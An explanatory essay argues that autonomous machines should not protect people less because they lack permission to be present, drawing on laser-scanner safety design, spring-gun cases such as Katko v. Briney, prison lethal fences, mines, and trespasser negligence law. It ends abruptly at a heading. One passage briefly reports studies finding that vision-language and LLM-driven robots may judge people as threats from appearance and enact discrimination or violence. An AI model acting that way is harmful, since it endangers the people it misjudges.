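# Keeping harm avoidance separate from authorization status in autonomous systems

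## The question and the terms it needs

Warehouse robots, driverless vehicles and software that runs machinery work near people, and are designed to avoid injuring them. Many of these systems also store information about who is allowed where. The question is whether a system should ever try less hard to avoid hurting someone because that person lacks permission to be there. Harm avoidance is what a system does to keep from injuring people: detecting them, slowing, stopping, steering away, limiting force. Authorization status, or "permission" for short, is whether a person is allowed to be in a place, either as a fact or as a system's record of that fact.

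### A robot cell and four people

Suppose a warehouse has a robot arm that lifts crates off a conveyor and stacks them on pallets. The arm is surrounded by a fence with one locked gate and a badge reader beside it. When someone holds a badge to the reader, a computer checks the badge against a list and unlocks the gate if the holder has permission. Inside the fence, a laser scanner sweeps the area around the arm at shin height, and the robot stops if the scanner detects anything too close. In many real installations, opening the gate would also stop the robot. This example omits that link to make it easier to distinguish what the badge reader does from what the scanner does.

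Four people enter the fenced area on the same evening. A technician badges in to clear a jammed crate. A cleaner follows the technician through the gate before it shuts. An employee's child crawls through the gap where the conveyor passes the fence. After closing time, a burglar climbs over the fence to look for parcels to steal.

| Person | Badge record | Permission in fact | Scanner signal near the arm |
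|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | One permitted entry | Yes | Object present: robot stops |
| Cleaner | None | Unclear | Object present: robot stops |
| Child | None | No | Object present: robot stops |
| Burglar | None | No | Object present: robot stops |

The badge records do not distinguish the cleaner from the burglar. The scanner signal does not distinguish anybody from anybody.

### Is anyone there, and may they be there?

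A safety laser scanner sends out pulses of infrared light and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 20 nanoseconds has travelled about six metres, so the object that reflected it is about three metres away. SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016) describes one such device, in which a rotating mirror spreads the pulses across up to 275 degrees. Any object inside a preset protective field makes the scanner switch its safety output, and the machine's control system must then stop the dangerous movement. The installer also sets the size of the smallest object that the scanner must reliably detect, between 30 and 200 millimetres.

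Nothing in that chain concerns identity. *Using laser scanners* (2015), by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, calls the scanners "primarily distance measurement instruments". The scanner in the cell does not distinguish a person from a dropped crate. The designer chose to treat every object as a possible person, because losing a little production by stopping for a crate is better than risking someone's leg by failing to stop.

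The arithmetic behind the protective field is just as indifferent to who is walking. Slovák, Melicher and colleagues (2021), in *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*, give the minimum distance as

S = (K × T) + C + robot reach + tool length + workpiece length

where K is a person's assumed approach speed, 1.6 metres per second, and T is the total time that the sensor, the controller and the robot need to bring the arm to rest. C is an allowance for someone reaching over the beam: 1,200 millimetres minus 0.4 times the scanner's height. Say the invented cell needs half a second to stop, its scanner sits 300 millimetres above the floor, the arm reaches 2 metres, the gripper adds 200 millimetres and a crate adds 300. The field must then extend 0.8 + 1.08 + 2.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 metres, or about 4.4 metres. The sum has no term for a badge. It does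 have a term for walking pace, and a burglar who runs will cover the same ground sooner.

The badge reader does a different job, which engineers call access control. This covers the locks, badges, tags, lists and signs used to decide or record who may enter. NIST's *access control*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as granting or denying specific requests, including requests to enter physical facilities. A companion entry, NIST's *physical access control system*, describes a system that handles authentication (whose badge is this?) and authorization (may that person enter?) at "access control points". The cell has one such point, the gate. The record therefore covers only one badge at one gate at one moment. It does not show how many people went through, whether they are still inside, or how near they are to the arm.

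A machine's danger zone is the space in which it can injure a person. Here, that is the area within about 2.5 metres that the arm, gripper and crate can sweep. The European Union's machinery regulation defines an exposed person as "any person wholly or partially in a danger zone". All four visitors become exposed persons when they come within reach of the arm, whatever their reason for being there.

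DGUV's guidance on a machine safety standard describes a safety function as a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. Stopping the arm on the scanner's signal is a safety function because, if it fails while the cleaner is standing next to the arm, the cleaner is immediately in danger. If the lock fails and lets everyone through, more people may enter, but the scanner still stops the arm for each of them.

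That changes if the designer saves money by removing the scanner and programming the robot to run whenever the badge system shows the cell as empty. The badge record is then a proxy, a fact that a system uses in place of the one it needs. The badge reader now serves as a safety device, though nobody chose or tested it for that purpose, and its first ordinary error, as with the cleaner, puts a person beside a moving arm.

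### Permission that is unknown, wrong or out of date

The cleaner's entry in the table is "unclear" because the company may allow cleaners into the cell but not have issued their badges yet, or it may allow them into the warehouse but not past the fence. The cleaner may not know either. A system that has to classify this person as permitted or not permitted will have to guess.

Records can also be wrong. If a clerk puts the technician's badge in the wrong group, the reader refuses it, and a colleague holds the gate open, then the one person whose job is to be in the cell has no record of entering it. If the burglar had stolen a badge instead of climbing the fence, the list would show a permitted entry. A machine programmed to take less care around people without permission would in practice take less care around people without a matching record, so it would be less careful around the technician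 than around the burglar with the stolen badge.

Permission also has limits of time and purpose. A contractor whose badge expires at six o'clock may still be on a ladder inside the fence a minute later, when the robot's arm would do the same damage as before. A technician may have permission to clear jams while the robot is halted but not to approach it at full speed.

Emergencies can also bring people who are not on the list into the cell. If the arm pins the technician against a pallet, a passing packer may climb in to help, or a firefighter may cut the fence. No sensible company would want either of them to wait to be added to the list. Yet the record would class them as intruders at the moment when the cell most needs to stay still.

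### Three claims of different strength

"Safety should not depend on permission" can mean at least three things, and people who agree on one may part company over another.

- No deliberate injury: a system never injures a person because they lack permission.
- Equal response: once a system has sensed a person, it does no less to avoid hurting them because they lack permission.
- Equal precaution: designers and operators do as much in advance to protect people without permission as they do to protect people with it.

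The requirement of no deliberate injury rules out a robot that swings at the burglar, but it does not obviously rule out one that keeps stacking crates while the burglar is in the way. Suppose a programmer, tired of false stops at night, adds a rule that if no badge has opened the gate since closing time, the robot should treat anything in the protective field as a fallen crate and keep working. The programmer has no wish to hurt anyone, but the arm may still strike the burglar or the child because the record listed nobody as permitted, so the requirement of equal response forbids the rule.

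Equal response is a minimum, so a system may do more to protect a stranger than an expert. The cell might let a trained technician work beside a slowly moving arm but stop completely for anyone it cannot identify. The claim also allows the warehouse to act on permission in other ways. The robot can stop for the burglar while the building locks its outer doors, sounds an alarm and calls the police.

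Equal precaution requires much more, and a designer can reject it while accepting both no deliberate injury and equal response. The designer of the cell might reason that technicians go in every day, so they get training, good lighting, an emergency stop button within reach and a padlock that keeps the power off while they work. Burglars go in perhaps once in ten years, so the company will not light the top of the fence for them or teach them where the stop button is, though the robot will still stop if the scanner detects one.

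Amazon describes a precaution of this selective kind. Some workers in its warehouses wear a vest that signals the robots to slow down or take another route around them. The robots don't respond this way to people without a vest, though they may have other safeguards.

The child is a harder case for the designer, because an installer who expects only adult technicians may choose a detection size that suits an adult's leg but is too coarse for a small child's. The cell meets equal response because the robot would stop for any child it sensed, but the robot may never sense this one. The gap comes from a decision made months earlier about whom to expect. However, the fence is also a precaution, and it mostly protects people who have no permission to enter. Anyone defending equal precaution has to say whether "as much" refers to money and effort or to the remaining risk, because the same cell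 can pass by one measure and fail by the other.

Slovák and colleagues built an experimental cell that comes close to the invented one. A depth camera monitored the floor, supply trolleys carried radio tags, and a safety technician could in principle exempt a particular trolley so that it passed through without slowing the robot. If a person was carrying an exempt tag, the system was designed to cancel the exemption and react as it would to anyone else. On this point the design satisfies a strong form of equal response, because no tag can exempt a person.

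The same team also tested a mode without the human-recognition step, on the ground that people "were not allowed to enter the robotic workplace". This mode relied on a rule about who was permitted to enter instead of checking whether anyone was there. The camera still registered objects, so the robot would have slowed for a person with no tag as it would for any unexplained shape. By the program's logic, a person holding an exempt tag would have counted as a trolley. Nobody was relying on this mode for protection, since Slovák and colleagues ran the trials at reduced speed with a supervisor watching. At the camera's highest resolution, the team predicted a processing time of about 0.66 seconds per image without human recognition and 1.89 seconds with it. At 1.6 metres per second, the extra 1.23 seconds adds nearly two metres to the distance that the robot needs, so a designer might be tempted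 to save that space by assuming that people will obey the rule.

Other designs respond to occupancy alone. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot with a neural network that estimates how much of the surrounding space is occupied. The robot stops if the figure passes 0.1 per cent in the inner zone, and slows to 70 per cent of its normal speed if the figure passes that threshold only in the outer zone. During the factory trial, authorized workers repeatedly triggered these reactions while loading and unloading materials. The monitor is a research prototype without safety certification. Most of the stops and slowdowns in a system like this will protect permitted people, so a designer who weakens the reaction to protect intruders less also weakens a protection that workers use throughout the day.

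### Permission and threat

Permission, which concerns whether a person may be in a place, is also separate from threat, which concerns what that person is likely to do to others. People tend to confuse the two because the word "burglar" suggests danger, which makes it seem natural for a machine to worry less about the burglar's safety. But the burglar in the cell may be unarmed, frightened and lying under the arm with a broken ankle, and the authorized technician may have quarrelled with a colleague and be about to switch off the scanner while that colleague is inside.

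If the burglar attacks the technician with a crowbar, there may be a case for using force to stop the attack, and it would be just as strong if the burglar had a valid badge. If the burglar had no badge but also no crowbar and attacked nobody, that case would disappear, because any justification for the force came from the threat. The burglar is also a trespasser, which in law means a person on land without the consent of its possessor or another legal right to be there. The law of negligence has its own rules about what the occupier, the person or body in control of the premises, owes to trespassers. The child is also a trespasser in this sense but threatens nobody.

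Software that judges people from pictures can confuse these matters. *FairLens* (2026), a test of fairness in vision-language models (AI models that interpret images and text together), includes questions on whether a pictured person looks like a threat or appears "suspicious based on visible cues", and on which of the person's harmless features an observer might misread. Neither kind of answer shows whether the person has permission to be there, and a guess from clothing or posture is weak evidence of intent. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) warns that a robot that assigns someone a high security-risk score may expose that person to police, security services and physical violence.

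The laser scanner in the cell treats the technician and the burglar alike because its signal cannot distinguish them. Newer equipment does not have that limitation. Fraunhofer IOSB's *SafeInLoc*, a German research demonstrator, combines cameras with radio tags, and its developers plan to derive findings such as "person without tag". Vision-language models increasingly interpret a robot's surroundings and select its actions, according to *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark that found safety deficiencies across sixteen models. In systems like these, the sensor no longer guarantees an equal response, so a designer who wants one has to specify it.

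## Devices built to injure intruders

The weakest of the three claims, no deliberate injury, needs defending because landowners, prison authorities and armies have all used devices that violate it. Of these devices, the spring gun has the longest record in the courts. It is a firearm rigged so that an intruder fires it by stepping on a wire or opening a door. It needs no list of permitted people, because the owner sets it where nobody with permission should be and assumes that whoever triggers it is an intruder.

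### A shotgun in an empty farmhouse

The best-known case on spring guns is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Bertha Briney inherited a farmhouse in 1957, and nobody lived there afterwards. Over the next ten years, intruders broke its windows and took household goods. She and her husband, Edward, boarded up the doors and windows and posted "no trespass" signs, and Edward complained to the sheriffs of two counties. On June 11, 1967, three days after the latest break-in, the couple fixed a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the knob of the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered the barrel towards the legs at his wife's suggestion. He said he set the gun "because I was mad and tired of being tormented". Nobody could see the gun from outside, and no sign mentioned it.

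Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a gas station attendant, climbed in through a porch window with a friend to look for old bottles and fruit jars. The two had taken some from the house before. When Katko opened the bedroom door, the shot blew away part of his shin bone. He spent 40 days in hospital, and his leg healed shorter. He pleaded guilty to stealing property worth less than $20 and was fined $50. Then he sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 for his injuries and $10,000 in punitive damages.

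The trial judge had told the jurors that owners may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force that will kill or cause great bodily injury, even against a trespasser who is breaking the law. A spring gun could be justified only against someone committing a violent felony or one punishable by death, or endangering human life. The Supreme Court approved these instructions as settled law and let the award stand. It did not decide whether a burglar may ever receive punitive damages, because the Brineys had not raised that point at trial.

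Justice Larson dissented. Edward Briney had testified that he meant to scare intruders and had set the gun "low so it couldn't kill anybody", and Larson thought the judge should have clearly asked the jury whether the couple intended to shoot anyone. He would have allowed owners of buildings with valuable contents to use devices that repel intruders without seriously injuring them. He also objected that punitive damages let a criminal profit from his own crime. But Larson accepted that an owner who set a gun in an unoccupied building in order to kill or seriously injure an intruder would be liable, so he disagreed with the majority mainly about how to establish that an injury was deliberate.

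Iowa's legislature later removed that difficulty from the criminal law. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2025), a provision that dates from the 1979 Code, makes it a crime to set "in any place" a spring gun or trap that is meant to be sprung by a person and can cause that person serious injury. A prosecutor does not have to show that the owner wanted to hurt anybody. The provision has no exception for warning signs.

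### How English law turned against the spring gun

English judges had once been more generous to landowners. In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man gathering nuts in a wood trod on a wire and was wounded by a spring gun. He knew the owner had hidden nine or ten of them there. The court found for the owner, though the judges admitted that the owner could not lawfully have shot the man in person. Mr Justice Holroyd reasoned that, since the man had notice of the guns, setting one off "was his act".

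The decision caused a public outcry, and in 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to kill or inflict grievous bodily harm. In *R v Cockburn* (2008), the Court of Appeal for England and Wales explained that poverty and hunger after the Napoleonic Wars had driven people to trespass in search of food, and that landowners had responded with guns and traps. The ban remains in section 31 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861 and has always exempted devices that protect a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise.

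The court decided *Bird v Holbrook* (1828) a year after the first ban, but under the older common law. Thieves had taken flowers and roots from a walled tulip garden, so the owner put a spring gun in it. The gun injured a man who had been given no notice of it and had gone in to retrieve a stray peafowl. He won his case. Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in *Ilott*, relied mainly on the lack of notice. He reasoned that a gun nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, so its owner must mean it to injure. Mr Justice Burrough gave the broader reason that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

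The Supreme Court of Iowa first dealt with the question in *Hooker v. Miller* (1873), in which a vineyard owner had set a hidden gun against grape thieves. The court assumed that the injured man was a thief and still held the owner liable. It reasoned that it did not matter how wicked or criminal the trespasser was, because the rule limited what owners may do to protect property. Making grape theft a crime did not mean that stopping it required more violence. The court left open whether a warning would have protected the owner from liability.

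### What the owner could do in person

Burrough's reason became the main argument against spring guns. Courts apply it by limiting the device to the force the owner could lawfully use if present, which can be called the in-person rule. An owner may push a thief out of the door but may not shoot one to save a jar, so the owner may not set a gun to shoot one either.

The rule that owners may not do with a device what they could not lawfully do in person is firm for serious injuries but looser for minor ones. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, pointed out that owners may put up barbed wire and spiked railings, though they could not lawfully inflict the same cuts by hand on a harmless trespasser. They doubted that the common law had any general principle against doing indirectly what one may not do directly. Courts tolerated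 barbed wire, they argued, because the injury is slight, the danger is visible or at least familiar, and an owner often has no other practical way to keep people out. For devices likely to kill or maim, they found American courts unanimous that an owner may not use them against a mere trespasser.

Barbed wire is also a problem for the claim of no deliberate injury, because it cuts people who climb where they have no permission to be. The best reply is that the wire is meant to stop people from climbing, and that the owner would be just as pleased if nobody ever touched it. Edward Briney could hardly have said the same of his loaded gun, since it could not deter intruders who didn't know it was there.

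The other common argument is that these devices can injure the wrong person. As Bohlen and Burns put it, a spring gun cannot distinguish a lawful visitor from an intruder. One killed a policeman in Virginia who was checking that a shop door was locked. Nigel Cockburn, the defendant in the English case of 2008, had rigged a steel frame with about twenty nails to swing down when anyone opened his shed. It struck an army officer who was lawfully investigating the property and had luckily raised an arm in front of his face. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California warned that devices "without mercy or discretion" endanger children, firefighters and police.

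Part of this argument would still apply to a machine that could tell people apart, because identifying the wrong person is only one of the errors that worried Bohlen and Burns. A device also cannot choose the right amount of force, or tell an intruder to leave before using any. The California court added that someone on the spot may realize that deadly force is unnecessary. A machine with cameras and a loudspeaker could issue a warning and might recognize a child or a firefighter's uniform. It would still have trouble with the cleaner whose badge record is missing, and it might not notice that a burglar had given up.

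Even if engineers solved all of that, the in-person rule would still apply. The shotgun in the farmhouse hit exactly the sort of person the Brineys had in mind, a thief on a return visit, so perfect recognition would not have spared Katko's leg or helped the Brineys in court. If Edward Briney had been sitting on the bed holding the gun, certain of who was at the door and what he wanted, he still could not lawfully have shot Katko over some old bottles.

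A householder who honestly but wrongly takes a visitor for a dangerous burglar may have a defence, but in *State v. Green* (1921) a South Carolina court refused that defence to a man whose spring gun had killed an intruder. The court reasoned that a person in the house must actually believe in the danger, and that such a person might have seen there was none. Bohlen and Burns thought this reasoning sound. An owner who relied on a machine's confident but wrong classification would face the same objection, because no one present would have held the mistaken belief.

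### Deterrence, distance and warnings

The Brineys had real grounds for complaint, since they had tried boards, locks, signs and the police, and none had worked. Bohlen and Burns accepted that the owner of a large tract cannot patrol every boundary and must rely on something other than people. Larson wrote of owners whose buildings hold the valuables of a lifetime. In *Use of Force in Protecting Property*, Getzler (2006) argues more generally that fewer potential criminals may offend if they know that owners may use some force themselves, and that private action can usefully supplement a blunt and inefficient state.

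Many people found this persuasive. After the jury's verdict, a bill to authorize deadly force in defence of property narrowly failed in Iowa's legislature. Andrew McClurg, a law professor who had taught the case for 30 years, told the legal newsletter Coverage Opinions that his students used to split about evenly on whether the verdict was just, though fewer now side with the Brineys. Students were particularly bothered that the couple had to sell eighty acres of their farm to pay the damages.

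Deterrence is a poor defence of the Brineys' own gun, however, because Edward Briney admitted keeping it secret to preserve the element of surprise. An owner who wants to deter thieves has to tell them about the gun, which raises the question of whether a notice makes the shooting lawful, as the judges in *Ilott* thought.

In *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840), a case about poisoned chickens, the Supreme Court of Connecticut gave the fullest reply to the argument that trespassers who ignore a warning consent to being injured. The court described the owner of a hundred-acre field who announces that he will be there with a loaded gun and will fire at any trespasser. Someone enters anyway, hoping not to be shot, and the owner shoots. Everyone agreed that this would be unlawful. A trespasser in a wood full of spring guns also knows the danger and hopes to avoid it, and in both cases the owner has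 arranged the shooting. The court added that if ignoring a warning amounted to consent, the state could justly impose the death penalty for every offence, since anyone can avoid punishment by obeying the law.

Bohlen and Burns thought that where an owner may lawfully use some force, a notice can replace the spoken warning the owner would otherwise have to give. This helps explain why courts accept barbed wire. But a notice does not increase the amount of force the owner may use. Bohlen and Burns also found that courts consistently refused to treat people who wrongly put themselves in danger as having lost all right to safety. Whether wrongdoers morally forfeit part of that right is a separate dispute.

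### Force against a threat to life

The judge's instructions in *Katko* did not rule out force against an intruder who endangers life. As with the burglar and the crowbar, the threat justifies the force. Such intruders usually have no permission to be where they are, but that does not justify deliberately injuring them. Katko threatened nobody, so the Brineys could not justify shooting him.

*Ceballos* applied the same distinction to an occupied home. Don Ceballos lived above his garage in California and sometimes slept in the garage itself. After someone tried to force the garage doors, he wired a loaded .22 pistol to one of them. Two unarmed teenage boys came back one afternoon while he was out, and the pistol shot a sixteen-year-old in the face. Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar had he been at home. The Supreme Court of California held that a burglary justifies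 deadly force only if it threatens death or serious injury, or someone reasonably believes that it does. Only the boys were on the premises, so the burglary threatened no one. The court also refused to adopt the exception for traps in criminal cases, because an owner's guilt would then depend on who happened to open the door.

England's exemption for traps set in homes at night is a cruder attempt to deal with threat. A burglar in a house after dark is more likely to meet the people who live there, so Parliament used the place and the hour as a proxy for danger. The exemption applies even if the owners are away on holiday, but it covers only this one offence, and the owner can still be liable under other laws.

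### Prison fences that kill

American prisons use electrified fences that injure people who try to leave without permission, whereas a spring gun injures people who enter without it. The California Code of Regulations' *Lethal Electrified Fences* describes such a fence as carrying high voltage for "the lethal infliction of injury" to prisoners who try to escape. California switched on its first in 1993, at Calipatria. According to Prison Legal News' *California DOC Starts Use of Electric Fence*, it carried 650 milliamperes, and about 70 is enough to kill. The fence stood between two others so that nobody would touch it by accident. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the prison would then staff only two of its twelve gun towers.

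Lethal electrified fences are still lawful and in use. *Statewide Electrified Fence Project* (1997), a notice from California's prisons department, covered 29 existing and planned prisons. In 2026 the department finished moving condemned prisoners off its separate death rows. According to its *Condemned Inmate Transfer Program (CITP)*, participants went to institutions with a lethal electrified fence. The Arkansas Code's *Electric fencing* (2018) allows high-voltage fences at medium and maximum security prisons, with signs in English and Spanish that read "deadly voltage".

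Calipatria's warden defended the fence with a version of the in-person rule, saying, "We already had a lethal perimeter." On this view, if a guard in a tower may shoot an escaping prisoner, the state may use a wire instead. Police1 reported that a defender of the federal Bureau of Prisons' "stun-lethal" fences made the same comparison. The bureau planned these fences, which knock a person down at the first attempt, for seven sites.

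The comparison between the fence and a guard works only if the guard would be entitled to kill everyone who touches the wire. The United Nations' nonbinding 1990 principles on the use of firearms permit officers to shoot an escaping prisoner only when this is strictly necessary and the prisoner is a danger to life. American states often give guards more latitude than that. Even so, a guard can see that the person at the fence is confused, or has stopped and raised both hands. With the fence, an attempt to leave is taken as a sign of danger, and no one checks whether the particular person is dangerous. Prison Legal News' *Lethal Prison Electric Fences May Violate International Law* reports that California's fences also electrocuted about 3,000 migrating birds in their first five years.

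These fences break the rule against deliberate injury with the state's approval. They are also avoidable. Balster (2025), in *Correctional Facility Perimeter Security Helps Facilities Block Contraband and Reinforce Security*, describes perimeters that combine non-lethal electric fencing with taut wires that raise an alarm on contact. The shock may still hurt, but a guard then decides how to respond.

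### Mines and sentry guns

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer such mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, citing the threat from Russia, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. The convention's terms prevented Ukraine from completing a withdrawal while at war, so it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations instead. Russia never joined and has laid mines widely in Ukraine.

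The five states that left are still bound by a 1996 protocol on mines. It generally requires an army to mark, fence and monitor minefields whose mines do not destroy or deactivate themselves, so that civilians stay out. A civilian does not lose legal protection from attack by climbing the fence, because under the law of war civilians lose that protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Gathering firewood in a prohibited military area does not count as taking part, even if the person has passed warning signs, but clearing a path through the mines for attacking troops very likely does. Being in the area is still more dangerous, because soldiers may mistake the person for a fighter or kill them in a lawful attack on a nearby military target.

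The fence and signs are there to protect civilians. Treating them as a civilian's consent to being blown up would repeat the reasoning of *Ilott v Wilkes*. A buried mine cannot distinguish a person gathering firewood from a soldier, which is a large part of the case for banning it. The convention does not ban a mine that a soldier detonates by remote control after seeing who is there.

An automated sentry gun could in principle make some of these distinctions. South Korea's SGR-A1, which Samsung developed in the 2000s for the border with the North, combined cameras and a machine gun with a voice system that could ask for a password. The password tests permission, so a lost farmer would fail just as an infiltrator would. The manufacturer said the gun could not fire without a human decision. Israel likewise put soldiers at the controls of the remote-operated guns it installed along the Gaza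 barrier. No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so they fall under the general law of war, which treats a person of doubtful status as a civilian. A gun programmed to shoot anyone without the password would instead treat that person as a combatant.

### Robots on patrol

Security robots sold to businesses and homeowners mostly watch and report. In *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, Meyerowitz (2019) describes a robot from Turing and Segway Robotics that patrols, sends alerts and collects evidence. In a demonstration video, a hooded man looking through windows runs away when two of the robots approach. Meyerowitz uses *Katko* to consider whether an owner could have a robot seriously injure a thief.

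Suppose the owner of the warehouse with the burglar bought a patrol robot that could grab or strike people. In Iowa, an owner may use reasonable force to protect property, but the Iowa Code's *Defense of property* does not authorize a spring gun or trap "left unattended and unsupervised" for that purpose. The limit on force would be the same even if a robot on wheels did not count as a trap, or if an employee watching a screen counted as supervision. The employee could not lawfully break the burglar's arm to save a parcel, and so could not lawfully have the robot do it.

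English law has an odder gap, which concerns electrical devices. Section 31 covers spring guns, man-traps and any "other engine" calculated to kill or cause grievous bodily harm. In 1963 a court held that a man who had run live wires to a French window to keep his wife out of the house had not set an engine, because the device was electrical, not mechanical. Cockburn tried a similar defence, arguing that his spiked frame was moved only by gravity. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument and said that courts should look at such devices pragmatically. On these precedents, a robot that swings a steel arm is more likely to count as an engine than an electrified door handle, although the handle may be just as deadly. Other offences could still cover the handle.

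A robot's owner cannot avoid the limit on force by saying that the robot was defending itself. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, note that American law treats a robot as property, with no right to self-preservation. A burglar who kicks the robot is damaging equipment, and the robot may use no more force than its owner could use to save a camera. Zhu and colleagues recommend that robotics companies say publicly that a person's well-being matters more than the robot's survival in any physical conflict. The robot can still sound an alarm, film the burglar and call the police. The Brineys could not arrange any of these for an empty house several miles from their home.

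## What the law of negligence requires toward trespassers

Few owners of machines want to hurt anyone, so most injuries to people without permission raise the question of how careful an owner has to be. The spring-gun cases do not settle that question, but the law of negligence addresses it. A person who owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care and so causes an injury must pay for it. From the nineteenth century, English and American courts made the extent of that duty depend on whether the injured person had permission to be on the land. Judges and legislatures have since undone part of this. They have added the most protection for people whom the owner already knows to be in danger, and the least for people whom nobody expected.

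### Customers, guests and trespassers

Driscoll's *The Law of Premises Liability in America* (2006) sets out the three traditional categories of people who enter land. An invitee enters land open to the public or comes to do business with its possessor, as a shop customer does. The owner must take reasonable care for an invitee's safety. A licensee enters only because the possessor consents. Dinner guests are usually licensees, despite their invitation, and the owner need only warn them of dangers they are unlikely to notice. The third category is trespassers, whom the owner must not injure deliberately or through "willful and wanton" misconduct, which lies between deliberate injury and gross negligence.

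Suppose a building's owner knows about a hole in the floor of an unlit corridor. The owner would have to cover or fence off the hole for customers, and warn a dinner guest about it. If only trespassers ever used the corridor, the owner could generally leave the hole as it is.

The usual justification was that people who enter without a right to do so take the risk of what they find. The categories also saved time, because a judge who classed the injured person as a trespasser could often dismiss the claim before a jury heard it.

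### How English law changed

In *Addie v Dumbreck* (1929), a Scottish colliery hauled coal across a field with a wire rope that ran round a wheel. The company knew that local people used the field as a playground and a short cut, and had tried unsuccessfully to keep them out. An employee started the machinery, and it killed a small boy. The House of Lords held that the boy was a trespasser, so the company would be liable only if someone had hurt him deliberately or with reckless disregard of his presence. The likelihood that trespassers would be there did not give the company a duty to protect them.

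Many lawyers thought the rule in *Addie* was harsh, and judges found a way around it. If an owner had tolerated trespassers for long enough, a court could hold that the owner had given them permission, which made them licensees. Everyone understood that the permission was imaginary, but under the rule, a judge who wanted to protect a child first had to find that the child was allowed to be there.

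The House of Lords (1972) abandoned both the rule and the pretence in *British Railways Board v Herrington*. In June 1965, a six-year-old boy wandered away from his friends in a London meadow, crossed a chain-link fence that people had trodden down to about ten inches, and touched a live rail. Railway staff knew that children had been on the line some weeks before. Mending the fence would have cost little. All the Law Lords found the railway liable, but for different reasons.

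Lord Reid asked what a conscientious and humane person with the occupier's own knowledge, skill and resources would have done. A poor smallholder might therefore avoid liability where a railway would not, since trespassers "must take the occupier as they find him". Lord Diplock put more weight on knowledge. In his view, an occupier has no duty to inspect the land or ask whether trespassers are coming. But an occupier who actually knows facts that make a trespasser's presence likely and the place dangerous cannot avoid liability by failing to draw the obvious conclusion. An occupier should act on a smaller chance of a trespasser when the danger is worse, so a live rail calls for precautions that a shallow ditch does not.

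Lord Reid also separated two duties that correspond roughly to equal response and equal precaution. He accepted that even under *Addie* an occupier had to behave humanely toward a trespasser already known to be there. He described taking care in advance for trespassers who will probably come as a duty "of a different order". *Herrington* moved English law some way toward that larger duty, but still gave trespassers much less protection than visitors.

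The Law Lords had defined the new duty in such different ways that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, received a request in 1976 to examine it, according to *Judges, child trespassers and occupiers' liability*. Parliament then replaced the judges' rule with the *Occupiers' Liability Act 1984*. Under section 1(3), an occupier owes a duty to someone who is not a visitor if three conditions hold:

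- The occupier knows of the danger, or has reasonable grounds to believe that it exists.
- The occupier knows that the person is near the danger or may come near it, or has reasonable grounds to believe so.
- It is reasonable, in all the circumstances, to expect the occupier to offer the person some protection against the risk.

Parliament specified that the second condition applies whether or not the person has lawful authority to be there. When all three conditions hold, the occupier must take reasonable care to see that the danger does not injure the person. A warning may be enough, and the occupier owes nothing for risks that the person willingly accepts. The *Occupiers' Liability Act 1957* gives visitors a "common duty of care" without requiring them to satisfy the three conditions.

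John Tomlinson was 18 when he dived into a lake in a Cheshire country park, hit the bottom and broke his neck. He had permission to be in the park, but the council had prohibited swimming, so he became a trespasser when he went in to swim. He lost his case against the council in the House of Lords in 2003. In the speeches in *Extracts from the House of Lords Judgement*, Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the risk came from the dive, since the lake was no more dangerous than any other, and that Tomlinson would have learned nothing from a warning. He also said that the council would not have had to do any more for a lawful swimmer, so Tomlinson's lack of permission made little difference to the result.

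### American exceptions for known, frequent and young trespassers

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts may follow or ignore. Under section 333 of the Second Restatement (1965), a possessor of land generally owes trespassers no duty of reasonable care. The next six sections contain exceptions.

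| Section | Trespassers protected | Source of the danger | What the possessor must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 | People who constantly enter a limited area | An activity that could kill or seriously injure | Carry it on with reasonable care |
| 335 | People who constantly enter a limited area | A hidden, artificial condition that could kill or seriously injure | Take reasonable care to warn |
| 336 | Anyone the possessor knows, or has reason to know, is there | Any activity | Carry it on with reasonable care |
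| 337 | Known trespassers close to the danger | An artificial condition that could kill or seriously injure and that they may not notice | Take reasonable care to warn |
| 338 | Known trespassers close to the danger | A force under the possessor's immediate control | Take reasonable care to control it or to warn |
| 339 | Children likely to trespass | An artificial condition whose danger they will not understand | Take reasonable care to remove the danger or protect them |

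States adopt these exceptions one at a time. Missouri's highest court accepted a duty of reasonable care toward known trespassers before it accepted section 335 in *Humphrey v. Glenn*. An owner need not know who the frequent trespassers are. An Illinois court held that a railway owed reasonable care to people who crossed its tracks at one place, because a worn path showed that children habitually crossed there.

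Section 339 covers what lawyers call attractive nuisance. An early example was *Railroad Company v. Stout*, which the US Supreme Court decided in the 1870s. A child of about six was playing on an unlocked turntable, a platform for turning locomotives, when it crushed the child's foot, and the railway had to pay. Utah's Supreme Court, in a decision published by FindLaw, said the law treats children separately because they lack mature judgment and parents cannot always stop them from trespassing.

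*S.W. ex rel. Wacker v. Towers Boat Club* lists the requirements from the First Restatement of 1934. The possessor must have reason to expect children at the spot and to realize that a condition there could kill or seriously injure them. The children must be too young to see the risk, and keeping the condition as it is must be of little use compared with that risk. The case of the child who crawled through the conveyor gap in the warehouse would easily meet most of these requirements, but it would be difficult to show that the company should have expected children in a warehouse.

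### California drops the categories

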